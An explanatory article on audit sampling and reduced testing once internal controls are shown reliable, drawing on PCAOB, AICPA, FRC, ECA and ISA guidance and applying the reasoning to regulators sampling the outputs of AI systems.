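# Reduced sampling in audits of AI system outputs after control reliability is shown

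## What do auditors test, and how many items does it take?

Audit sampling means checking some of a set of records to reach a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors depend on it because a large company records far more transactions in a year than anyone could check. Companies also have their own procedures for preventing and catching errors, and an auditor who has evidence that those procedures work can check fewer records directly. The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. A regulator could check an AI system's outputs heavily during an initial calibration phase and, if the results were good, check fewer of them in a later reduced phase.

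According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, sampling became common at the start of the twentieth century, when American companies outgrew the older kind of audit, which had often covered every transaction. Some textbooks of the 1910s and 1920s mentioned testing less where a company's "internal check" was good, but few auditors accepted this in practice before the 1930s. A committee of the institute concluded in 1962 that auditing standards permitted statistical sampling, and a general standard on audit sampling followed in 1981.

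### Items, controls and deviations

An auditor might examine a company that pays 12,000 supplier invoices a year and requires a manager to approve each one before payment. Each paid invoice is an item, and the 12,000 together are the population, meaning all the items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The approval step is a control, a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors. An invoice paid without a manager's approval is a deviation from the control.

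A test of controls checks whether staff applied the control as prescribed, so the auditor pulls an invoice and looks for the approval. A substantive test checks whether the item itself is right, independently of the control, so the auditor compares the amount paid with the order, the delivery note and the agreed price. An item can fail the first test and pass the second. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee audits of US public companies, and the board's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of a payment that shows no evidence of the required approval but is properly authorised and recorded. The PCAOB therefore expects errors in the accounts to be less frequent than deviations from the control. The reverse case is more worrying, because a manager who signs without reading leaves an approval on every invoice, including any that are wrong,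 and a test of controls would pass them all.

Test results depend heavily on how the auditor defines a deviation and an item before drawing the sample. The AICPA recommends basing the definition of a deviation on the company's own procedure. If staff must stamp each paid invoice "Paid", an unstamped one is a deviation, but a general complaint that documents are poorly cancelled is not. If the company requires four approvals and the auditor considers one enough to rely on, the absence of the other three is not a deviation. Where one payment voucher covers several invoices and each needs its own authorisation, the item is the invoice line, not the voucher. An invoice that nobody can find ordinarily counts as a deviation.

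Auditors need to choose the population with the same care, because their conclusion applies only to the list they sampled from. To test whether a company billed every shipment, for example, they have to sample from the shipping records, since unbilled shipments would not appear in a sample of bills.

An auditor who follows all this can still go wrong in two ways. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every item would, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Non-sampling risk is the risk that the auditor uses the wrong test or misses a fault in an item they examine. It would remain even if the auditor checked all 12,000 invoices, and the AICPA points out that no sampling method measures it.

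In an audit of an AI system, the items are the system's outputs, such as answers, summaries or decisions. The population might be every output in a given month, if the log is complete. The controls are the filters that block some outputs, the monitors that flag suspicious ones and the human reviewers who approve or correct them. These controls usually belong to the operator, the company or agency that runs the system. A test of controls would check whether the filter ran on a given output, or whether a reviewer really looked at a flagged case. A substantive test would check whether the output itself was acceptable, which requires a reference check, the most trusted available judgement of whether an output is a failure, usually made by a qualified person. Non-sampling risk probably matters more here than with invoices, because a wrong medical summary that reads well is harder to spot than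 a missing signature.

### The size of a clean sample

Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large audit firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015) and found that the firms typically plan their control tests expecting to find no deviations. The mathematics is simplest in that case. The auditor chooses a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate they will accept in the population, and a confidence level, which is the probability that the sampling method will not pass a population with that failure rate.

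Suppose that the true failure rate is exactly the tolerable rate, *p*. An item drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and if the draws are independent, all *n* items in the sample are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the chance of passing a population that sits right at the limit. With a confidence level of *C*, the auditor wants that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*:

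(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerable rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the auditor divides ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.95 (−0.0513). The result is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items, and all of them must be sound.

| Tolerable rate | Items at 90% confidence | Items at 95% confidence | Items at 99% confidence |
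|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so at 95% confidence the sample size is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable rate. A tolerable rate ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many items, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of items with no failures at either confidence level.

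The formula works for both tests of controls and substantive tests, as long as each item either passes or fails. When the monetary size of an error matters, auditors often use other methods. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws items individually, because items drawn in groups from the same source tend to fail together.

The confidence level in the calculation above is the chance that the sample exposes a population at the limit. The probability that a population is good after a clean sample also depends on how likely it was to be good beforehand, which the formula leaves out. But according to *Audit sampling* (2023), a review of seven firms by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), auditors take a test at 95% confidence to mean a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated.

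### One deviation, then two

The PCAOB gives a single numerical example of a control test, in which the tolerable deviation rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items. If there are no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If there are two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. The example doesn't quantify these risks or cover the case of a single deviation, but the binomial distribution (the standard formula for the number of failures in a fixed number of independent draws) can be used to calculate the risk in all three cases.

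If the true deviation rate is exactly 5%, the chance that all 60 sampled items are sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The chance of exactly one deviation is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹, or 14.5%, so an auditor who accepts samples with up to one deviation passes such a population 19% of the time. Also accepting samples with exactly two deviations, which have a probability of 22.6%, raises the total to 42%. A footnote to the standard gives 5 to 10% as a level of risk that an auditor might have in mind, and accepting even one deviation puts the risk well above that range.

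| Deviations in 60 items | Rate in the sample | Risk of accepting this many or fewer when the true rate is 5% | Upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence | Sample size that would allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 19% | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 42% | 10.2% | 124 |

The last two columns come from tables in the AICPA guide. In the row for two deviations, the sample rate of 3.3% is the auditor's best estimate of the true rate and is well below 5%, but the sample does not rule out a true rate of 10%. An auditor who wants to allow for two deviations at the same confidence has to start with about twice as many items.

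Small samples that allow no deviations also lead auditors to reject good controls. If the auditor will tolerate a 5% deviation rate, a control with a true rate of 1% will still show at least one deviation in 59 items, and so fail the test, about 45% of the time. Testing 93 items and allowing one deviation lowers that failure rate to 24%. The PCAOB treats this error as a matter of efficiency, because an auditor who wrongly distrusts a good control does more substantive testing and ordinarily still reaches the right conclusion. Misstatements get through when the auditor wrongly trusts a bad control.

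Some plans let the auditor stop early. In a four-step plan that the AICPA sets out for a 5% tolerable rate and a 10% risk, the auditor stops after 50 items if there are no deviations and gives up the planned reliance on the control after four. With one to three deviations, the auditor draws about 50 more items at a time, up to a total of 203. If the true deviation rate is 0.5%, the auditor examines 65 items on average, against 77 under a fixed plan that allows one deviation. The plan's designer sets the steps in advance to keep the overall risk at 10%. Extending a sample without planning for it raises the risk slightly. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allow a team that finds a deviation to double the sample and accept the control if no more turn up. Starting from 59 items and one deviation, that rule raises the total risk of accepting a control with a 5% deviation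 rate from 4.8% to about 5.6%. Another firm usually changes its substantive tests instead, because it expects a larger sample to turn up more deviations.

The AICPA guide quotes the 60-item example in the same words from the 1981 standard, and the example will remain in AS 2315 after an amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026. The amendment belongs to a package built around QC 1000, a new standard on audit firms' quality control. The PCAOB postponed QC 1000 by a year, as CPA Practice Advisor reported in *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*, and its more recent changes to QC 1000 do not affect the December date. In AS 2315, the release containing the new text (PCAOB, 2024) changes only the last sentence of paragraph 11, on non-sampling risk. The old sentence states that adequate planning and supervision, and "proper conduct of a firm's audit practice",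 can reduce this risk to a negligible level, and it refers the reader to AS 1110, which the board is rescinding. The new sentence ends at "a firm's audit" and drops the reference.

So the board still treats non-sampling risk as something that good management can make negligible, and the sample-size arithmetic assumes that it is negligible. If an auditor overlooks one deviation in five, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the chance that a sample of 59 shows no deviations rises from 4.8% to 9%. An auditor who knew about the lapse could make up for it with a sample of 74, but no sample size makes up for a test that cannot detect the fault at all.

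### Population size and random selection

The size of the population does not appear in the formula. What matters on each draw is the share of items that are faulty, and 5% is the same share of 12,000 invoices as of 12 million. Size makes a difference only when the sample uses up a good part of the population, because each sound item that the auditor removes leaves the faulty ones as a larger share of the rest. The AICPA gives sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 5%, a risk of 5% and an expected deviation rate of 1%:

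| Items in the population | Items in the sample |
|---|---|
| 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 500 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 93 |

This helps anyone who audits a system with a huge output, but the assurance is about the failure rate, not the number of failures. Whether there are 12,000 invoices or 10 million AI outputs, the same 59 clean items support the conclusion that the failure rate is under 5%. That could still mean up to 600 bad invoices or up to half a million bad AI outputs.

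How the auditor picks the items matters much more. The term 1 − *p* is correct only if a faulty item is as likely to be drawn as a sound one. If approvals lapse in August while managers are on holiday, a sample of any size from March will miss the problem. The PCAOB therefore wants every item to have a chance of being selected and, ideally, a method that can draw from the whole period under audit.

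Selecting items at a fixed interval can produce an unrepresentative sample. The AICPA describes a construction company whose payroll lists its workers in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. An auditor who takes every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none of them, depending on the starting point. Using random numbers to select the names avoids this problem.

Many auditors have instead used haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without any deliberate pattern, such as by pulling vouchers from a drawer. This made sense when records were on paper. The FRC considers it more prone to bias than random selection and notes that companies can now usually export their transaction lists, which makes a random draw easy. In several of the audits it reviewed, the team had entered "random" in the sampling tool and then chosen items haphazardly. Five of the six firms in the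 survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection for control tests, and only one of those five mentioned requiring a larger sample when it was used. A larger sample does little to correct bias, because a person who avoids awkward files will keep avoiding them.

### Statistical and judgemental samples

Under the definition that the FRC takes from the British standard, a sample is statistical if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including the sampling risk. A sample that lacks either feature is non-statistical, or judgemental. For example, an auditor who selects 60 invoices with a random-number generator but evaluates them without probability theory has taken a judgemental sample.

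US rules permit both statistical and judgemental sampling. The PCAOB accepts that either can provide sufficient evidence and lets the auditor choose by weighing cost against effectiveness. It adds that a properly applied judgemental sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. With a judgemental sample, the auditor also can't quantify the sampling risk, which would matter to a regulator who had to justify a decision to an operator or a court.

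Auditors can also hand-pick items, such as every payment above a certain amount or every invoice from a suspicious supplier. This is often the best way to find trouble, but the results apply only to the items examined. To draw conclusions about the rest, the auditor has to sample them separately.

### What the large firms do

Christensen and colleagues asked open-ended questions of the national offices of the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. Three of the six used statistical methods for control tests, and the other three relied on judgement but gave their staff guidance based on statistical theory. Among the five firms that supplied numbers, confidence levels were typically 90 to 95%, and tolerable deviation rates ranged from 5 to 10%. If no deviations are expected, these inputs give samples of 22 items (10% tolerable rate, 90% confidence) to 59 items (5% tolerable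 rate, 95% confidence). One firm went as low as 60% confidence, perhaps for audits that do not include a separate opinion on the company's controls. At that confidence level, a 10% tolerable rate requires only 9 items.

These samples are small because the firms tolerate deviation rates of 5 to 10%. That may be reasonable for an approval step on invoices, because many deviations do no harm and the auditor has other evidence. An auditor of AI outputs who used the same sample sizes would also be accepting those tolerable rates.

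The later British figures are similar. For a control that operates many times a day, the FRC found sample sizes of 10 to 60 items, with the extremes reserved for special situations. Two firms let a team plan for one deviation if it tests 40 items instead of 25. Six of the seven firms based their control samples on a statistical model. By the formula, finding no deviations in 25 items rules out deviation rates above about 9% at 90% confidence. Finding none in 10 items rules out only rates above about 21% at the same confidence.

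Auditors test very few items when a control operates rarely: 4 to 11 for a weekly control, 2 to 4 for a monthly one and 1 to 3 for a quarterly one. These sample sizes have little statistical justification. If a company made errors in 3 of its 12 monthly reconciliations, a random sample of 4 would miss all three about a quarter of the time.

Substantive samples vary more in size. The firms in the American survey reported samples of 1 to 200 items, mostly between 10 and 100. The FRC entered the same case into each of the seven British firms' calculators, with a population worth £31.5 million, a £1.2 million error limit for the auditor to work to, a significant risk of misstatement, and no assurance from controls or any other procedure. The results ranged from 71 to 79 items. The zero-failure formula gives a similar number, since £1.2 million is 3.8% of the population's value and a tolerable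 rate of 3.8% at 95% confidence requires 78 items. At most of the firms, the number falls once the auditor enters evidence that the controls work.

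## How much smaller does the sample get once controls are shown reliable?

Auditors usually base this reduction on the audit risk model. An error survives an audit only if it arises, the company's controls miss it, and each of the auditor's tests misses it too. If the auditor can put a probability on each of these steps, multiplying them gives the probability that the error survives. An auditor with good evidence that the controls work can then accept a weaker test at the end.

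### The audit risk model

The PCAOB sets out the model in an appendix to AS 2315:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

All five terms refer to a misstatement as large as the auditor is willing to tolerate in the account.

- AR, audit risk, is the chance the auditor will accept that such a misstatement is still undetected at the end of the audit.
- IR, inherent risk, is how likely the misstatement would be if the company had no controls.
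- CR, control risk, is the chance that the controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time.
- AP is the chance that analytical procedures and other substantive tests miss it, given that the controls did. An analytical procedure compares a total with what the auditor would expect, such as this year's spending with last year's.
- TD is the chance that the auditor's direct test of sampled items misses it, given that everything earlier did.

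The auditor chooses AR, assesses IR, CR and AP, and solves for TD:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

Suppose the auditor of the 12,000 invoices accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the cautious maximum. With no credit for controls or other tests, CR and AP are also 100%, and TD is 5%. If the auditor instead concludes that the controls would miss a material misstatement one time in ten, TD rises to 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%.

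TD takes the place of 1 − *C* in the zero-failure formula, so each value corresponds to a number of items that must all be sound. The table below uses the PCAOB's risk levels and a tolerable rate of 5%. (The PCAOB shows the 17% as 16%.)

| Control risk | TD with no other tests | Clean items needed | TD if other tests have a 50% risk of missing | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 | 10% | 45 |
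| 50% | 10% | 45 | 20% | 32 |
| 30% | 17% | 35 | 33% | 22 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | 100% | 0 |

Reliable controls cut the direct sample from 59 items to 14, or by about three quarters. The smaller sample is weak evidence on its own, since a population with a 5% failure rate would pass about half the time. The auditor accepts this because the controls are supposed to make such a population unlikely.

For small tolerable rates, the sample size is approximately ln(IR × CR × AP / AR) divided by the tolerable rate. Because of the logarithm, each halving of control risk removes the same number of items, about 14 at a tolerable rate of 5%. The proportion saved hardly depends on the tolerable rate. At a tolerable rate of 0.1%, a control risk of 10% also cuts the sample by about three-quarters, from 2,995 items to 693, but that is still a lot to check.

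Testing the controls also takes work. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less for an auditor who wants to assess control risk as low and has no other evidence about the control. At 95% confidence, that requires checking 59 invoices for the manager's approval. The auditor then checks 59 approvals and 14 invoices instead of 59 invoices. This saves effort only if an approval is much quicker to check than an invoice, if the same control covers several accounts, or if the auditor has to test the controls anyway. Two of the seven British firms that the FRC reviewed test controls less routinely because their clients tend to have less mature controls. An auditor of AI outputs might save more effort by testing controls, since a computer can check from a log whether a filter ran, while a qualified person may need an hour to judge one output.

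### The European Court of Auditors' table

The European Court of Auditors (ECA), which audits the EU's spending, publishes minimum sample sizes based on the same model. It normally sets audit risk at 5% and combines AP and TD into a single detection risk, equal to AR / (IR × CR). Its auditors rate inherent risk as high (1.0) or not high (0.6), and controls as excellent (control risk of 0.15), good (0.25) or poor (1.0).

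The best case has an inherent risk of 0.6 and a control risk of 0.15. Detection risk is then 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.15), or about 0.55, so the direct tests need to provide only 45% confidence.

| Inherent risk | Controls | Confidence needed from direct tests | ECA minimum sample | Zero-failure formula at a 2% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Poor or untested | 95% | 150 | 149 |
| High | Good | 80% | 80 | 80 |
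| High | Excellent | 67% | 55 | 55 |
| Not high | Poor or untested | 92% | 125 | 123 |
| Not high | Good | 67% | 55 | 55 |
| Not high | Excellent | 45% | 30 | 30 |

The last column is a reconstruction. The ECA's table gives no tolerable rate, but a materiality limit of 2% reproduces all six sample sizes after rounding to the nearest five, as the ECA does. For example, with high inherent risk and good controls, detection risk is 20%, and ln 0.20 / ln 0.98 is 79.7, so the auditor needs 80 items.

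Moving from poor to excellent controls removes 95 items from the sample at either level of inherent risk, a 63% reduction from 150 and a 76% reduction from 125. Most of the reduction comes from moving from poor to good controls, which removes 70 items. Moving from good to excellent removes another 25, so an operator whose controls are already good would reduce audit effort fairly little by making them excellent.

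The ECA puts untested controls in the same row as poor ones, so an auditor can't use a smaller sample until someone has tested the controls, even if they are excellent. The sizes assume random selection, and the ECA adds 20% when auditors sample in two stages, for example by choosing programmes first and then payments within them.

### Why some direct testing remains

Even with excellent controls and lower inherent risk, the ECA requires 30 direct checks. One reason is collusion. If the clerk who enters an invoice and the manager who approves it work together, every false invoice will carry a proper approval, and a test of controls will find nothing wrong. Another is management override, when someone senior enough to run the controls bypasses them. The people who run an AI system could do this by turning off a filter for an important customer, or by telling reviewers to clear a backlog without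 reading it. The ECA also cites international auditing standards, under which auditors should test all material accounts whatever they think of the controls.

The PCAOB's appendix assumes that no control is completely effective, and the lowest control risk in its table is 10%. If inherent risk is at its maximum and there are no other tests, a control risk of 5% would make TD 100%, so the model would require no direct testing. The 10% minimum keeps the table from reaching that point. In several cells, the PCAOB indicates that a direct test of sampled items may be unnecessary, but only where other substantive tests provide part of the assurance.

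### A judgement about the controls

The auditor can calculate the sampling risk of a 14-item test, but the control risk that justified using only 14 items is a judgement. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who believes that the controls would stop a material misstatement about half the time enters 50% as the control risk.

A test of controls informs this judgement but doesn't produce the number. Finding an approval on all 59 sampled invoices shows that managers rarely skip the step, but control risk depends on whether they would notice a wrong amount. To measure that directly, the auditor would need known errors. If the control caught all 29 errors in a random sample, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. Few companies have 29 known errors to hand, so the auditor would probably have to plant them. This may be easier with an AI system,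 where an auditor could feed known bad outputs to the filter or the reviewers.

Overestimating the reliability of controls raises audit risk more than one might expect from the sample sizes. For a given sample, audit risk rises in proportion to control risk, while the sample needed to hold audit risk constant grows only with the logarithm of control risk. An auditor who assumes a control risk of 10% and checks 14 items has an audit risk of 5%. If the true control risk is 30%, the audit risk is 15%, and if the controls don't work at all, it is 50%. To keep the audit risk at 5%, the auditor would have needed to check 35 items in the first case and 59 in the second.

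Most of the British firms limit the auditor's discretion. Their central technical teams decide in advance how much confidence each kind of evidence can contribute, and staff pick from a drop-down list in the sample-size calculator. At most firms, reliance on controls is a yes-or-no choice. The FRC points out that confidence levels come from statistics about populations and are hard to assign to evidence that isn't statistical. Its inspectors found several teams that had overestimated the evidence from other procedures and so tested too few items to reach a conclusion. These teams usually didn't explain why they thought they had that evidence. Some other teams were reluctant to reduce their samples despite good evidence.

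The FRC's illustration assigns 60% confidence to controls and 30% to the direct sample, apparently adding them to reach the 90% listed for a high-risk balance. Under the audit risk model, the remaining risks multiply instead. Controls leave a 40% risk and the sample leaves 70%, so together they leave 28%, which is 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the sample would have to provide 75% confidence, which at a tolerable rate of 5% takes 28 clean items instead of 7. The FRC presents its figures as generic, and the firms' calculators may combine the evidence differently.

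American inspectors have found that relying on poorly tested controls can weaken the rest of an audit. The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits in which the auditor gave one opinion on the company's controls and another on its accounts. In 46 of them, the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion on controls, and in 39 of those, also for the opinion on the accounts. The inspectors attributed this partly to auditors who had planned their direct tests around controls that they hadn't tested properly. The inspectors were assessing the auditors' evidence, so these findings don't mean that the accounts were wrong.

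More recent figures cover serious deficiencies of every kind, so they don't isolate this problem. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates that 39% of the audits inspected in 2024 had at least one, and gives 20% for the four largest firms. Its examples include auditors who never examined how a manager had carried out a review, or never tested the reports the manager was reviewing. For the 2025 inspections, the rate at the four largest firms fell to 8%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The post's author doubts audits improved so quickly and suspects the regulator has become more lenient, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

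### Errors that every check misses

Researchers have also criticised the model for multiplying the risks. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches*, a thesis that traces the model to work by Elliott and Rogers, summarises the main objection, which is that the risks must be independent to be multiplied, but in practice they affect one another.

An auditor can give credit for the same controls twice when rating inherent risk and control risk. A company with strict approval may receive fewer bad invoices because staff know that a manager will look. An auditor who sees few past errors might then rate inherent risk as low and also rate the controls as excellent. In the ECA's table, that second rating would reduce the sample from 55 items to 30.

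Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied in inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The auditors' ratings of inherent risk and control risk were positively correlated, which Messier and Austen take as a sign that auditors recognise the connection and allow for it. Dusenbury and colleagues (2000) found that auditors based later risk assessments on earlier ones, as the model requires, and concluded that auditors need not automatically set inherent risk at the maximum as a precaution. Both results are reassuring about how auditors reason, but neither establishes that they adjust by the right amount, since the ratings would also be correlated if auditors were counting the same evidence twice.

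The connection between the controls and the auditor's direct test matters more for a reduced sample. Suppose that, of 100 possible misstatements, the controls would miss 10 and the direct test would miss 50. If the misses are independent, the test misses half of the 10 that the controls missed, so 5 of the 100 go undetected, which is the model's 5%. But if the 50 that the test misses include all 10 that the controls miss, 10 go undetected and the audit risk is 10%. The risk could also be lower than 5% if the test is especially good at finding what the controls miss.

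The PCAOB's definitions partly address this. TD is the chance of missing a misstatement *given that* the controls have already missed it, so multiplying the risks is correct even if they are related. But the auditor gets the 50% from a sample-size formula, which leaves out non-sampling risk.

Suppose a supplier sends a false delivery note with an inflated invoice. The manager finds that the two match and approves the payment. If the auditor compares the same two documents, the invoice will pass again, whether the sample has 14 invoices or 12,000. If half of the misstatements that get past the controls are of this kind, the audit risk with 14 items is 7.5%, and even checking every invoice can't bring it below 5%. Different evidence would help, such as a count of the goods in the warehouse. Similarly, if the operator's reviewer and the auditor's expert both read only a medical summary written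 by an AI system, both may miss an allergy that it leaves out, so the expert needs the patient's original record.

Defenders of the model can reply that it was never meant to be relied on this heavily. The PCAOB describes it as "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that affect the risks, and says some auditors find it useful in planning. The ECA likewise calls its table indicative, and tells auditors who cannot reach 95% confidence to find more evidence or narrow their conclusion. An auditor who doesn't use the model still has to decide how far to trust the controls, and writing down a figure such as 10% at least gives a reviewer something to challenge.

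This is a good defence of using the model to plan an audit. The defence is weaker when a firm builds fixed values for control reliance into a calculator its staff must use, because the result then determines how many items they check. A regulator who adopted a similar table for AI outputs would need separate evidence for the control risk in each row, and a direct test that doesn't rely on the same information as the controls.

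## How long does evidence about a control last?

An auditor who sets control risk at 10% bases that figure on tests from particular months. Applying it to later months or the following year assumes that the control still works as well. US auditors have to warn their readers about this. The model audit report in *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of a company's controls, includes a caution that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions" and that staff may follow them less closely.

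The period an auditor has to cover depends on the conclusion. For an opinion that the controls were effective on 31 December, the PCAOB requires evidence from a sufficient period, which can be shorter than the year. To reduce direct testing, the auditor needs evidence for the whole period in which they rely on the controls. If a company repairs a broken approval step in October and it then works long enough to be tested, the auditor can give a clean year-end opinion. But the repair is no reason to check fewer invoices from the spring. A regulator would face the same choice between judging an AI system as it is now and judging everything it produced over the year.

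### From an interim date to the end of the year

Auditors often test controls before the year ends. Suppose the company with 12,000 invoices pays 1,000 a month, and in early October the auditor finds approvals on all 59 invoices sampled from the first nine months. This result applies only to the 9,000 invoices from those months. If managers stopped approving invoices on 1 October, a quarter of the year's invoices would lack approval, and the sample would not show it.

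The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, which covers how auditors respond to identified risks, requires the auditor to decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months. The decision depends on how long that period is, how strong the earlier evidence was, how much the auditor plans to rely on the control, and whether anything significant has changed. If the control itself has changed significantly, the auditor should obtain evidence about the new version. Where the risk is low, the PCAOB accepts that asking the company's staff might be enough for this update, although it never accepts inquiry alone as the initial evidence that a control works.

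Testing a few extra items would show that a control had stopped working, but could easily miss a smaller rise in its deviation rate. If approvals stopped in October, a single invoice from the last quarter would show it. If the deviation rate rose to 10%, a sample of ten would contain no deviations about 35% of the time. Ruling out a 5% rate in the last quarter would take another 59 items, and the PCAOB sets no such minimum. So an auditor doing the update relies partly on the expectation that a control that worked for nine months will probably work for three more.

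The PCAOB warns that when auditors test an account balance directly at an interim date, the risk of missing a misstatement grows with the time left before year end. It tells them to consider whether managers will have a reason to misstate the accounts in the meantime. Auditors have to cover the remaining months with more direct tests, either alone or combined with tests of controls. This includes comparing the year-end balance with the interim one and investigating unusual amounts. If auditors find misstatements they did not expect, they should revise their risk assessment and may have to repeat the interim tests at year end.

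### Evidence from earlier audits

Most countries outside the United States base their auditing rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 330 lets auditors rely on evidence about a control for longer than the American rules do. The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2017), sets out the conditions.

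| Situation | PCAOB | ISA 330 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested the control earlier in the same year | Decide what more the remaining months need | Obtain evidence about significant changes, then decide what more the remaining months need |
| The auditor tested it in an earlier year and it has not changed | Obtain some evidence on its design and operation every year, possibly less than before | Retest at least once in every third audit |
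| It has changed in a way that affects the old evidence | Take the change into account in deciding how much to test this year | Retest this year |
| It addresses a significant risk | Obtain some evidence every year, as for any other control | Retest this year |

Under ISA 330, auditors can't assume that a control is unchanged. They have to ask about it and also observe it or inspect documents. They also have to test some controls in each audit, rather than testing all of them in one year and none in the next two. The third-audit rule sets the maximum interval between tests of a control, and weak general IT controls, staff changes or past deviations may call for an earlier retest.

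The PCAOB requires auditors to have current evidence about any control they rely on, and it has no three-year rotation for testing controls. Good results from earlier years can reduce how much evidence is needed. The board also wants auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

The audit risk model gives an idea of how much old evidence ought to lose in value. Suppose that a working control has a control risk of 10%, that it misses everything once it lapses, and that there is a 5% chance each year that it lapses without the auditor noticing. A year after the test, control risk is 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. After two years it is 18.8%. At a tolerable rate of 5% and an audit risk of 5%, the direct sample should then grow as follows:

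| Yearly chance of an unnoticed lapse | Items when the test is new | Items after one year | Items after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 5% | 14 | 21 | 26 |
| 10% | 14 | 27 | 33 |

Neither standard requires this calculation, and few auditors would know the chance of a lapse. But the table suggests why the check for changes matters so much. With a 2% chance of an unnoticed lapse, most of the reduction in sample size remains after two years, while with a 10% chance the required sample nearly doubles after one year.

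Direct tests that find no misstatements do not renew the evidence about a control. The PCAOB and the FRC both rule out inferring from such results that a control works. If suppliers sent no bad invoices this year, all 14 sampled invoices would be correct whether or not the managers were reading them. A regulator in the reduced phase would therefore have to keep testing the operator's filters and reviewers, even if every output in the smaller sample was acceptable.

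The IAASB is revising these international rules. It published a draft of a new ISA 330 on 5 August 2026 (IAASB, 2026), and comments are due by 15 December (*Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. The board expects to allow at least 18 months after approval, so auditors would probably not have to apply the new standard before 2029.

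The draft would allow more reliance on controls than the current standard does. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, the draft drops the requirement to test all material accounts directly. Auditors could test controls alone only if the inherent risk was neither significant nor at the higher end of the range, and the controls reduced the risk to an acceptably low level. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) expects that auditors may have to document more of their reasoning when they rely on controls alone.

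### Why one test can be enough for a program

Sampling suits controls that people carry out many times, because a manager may check one invoice properly and approve the next without checking it. But the PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that leave no documents or that depend mainly on giving two duties to different people.

Auditors often don't need a sample for an automated control either. Suppose the company replaces the manager with a program that blocks any invoice more than 2% above the order. The zero-failure formula assumes that each item has its own chance of failing, but a fixed program always treats the same input the same way. For invoices of a given kind, it either always works or always fails, so one test shows which. A second test, on an invoice below the limit, checks that the program doesn't simply block everything.

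This works only if the program the auditor tested is the one that ran all year. Auditors check this through general IT controls, which are the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. If any programmer could raise the 2% limit for an afternoon and then restore it, a test on another day would not detect the change.

EU guidance for auditors allows one test of each programmed control if the general IT controls work, and calls for at least 30 if they don't. If all 30 tests are clean, the zero-failure formula rules out a deviation rate above about 10% at 95% confidence. Without good general IT controls, the auditor has to allow for the program's results varying, much as a person's work may.

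### Benchmarking

The PCAOB lets auditors carry the test of an automated control into later years through a strategy it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In a later year, they can conclude that it still works without repeating the test, on two conditions:

- The general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
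- The auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline.

With benchmarking, the auditor therefore retests the company's ability to keep the control unchanged instead of retesting the control itself. It suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program within a stable application, particularly if the company has a reliable record of when each program in use was compiled. The PCAOB also considers it especially effective for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers see or alter the source code.

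An unchanged program can still stop working properly. A program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates, so a wrong entry in the table produces wrong interest even if the code is correct. The PCAOB also gives the example of a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts. The control is no longer effective once staff begin to post credits, which are negative.

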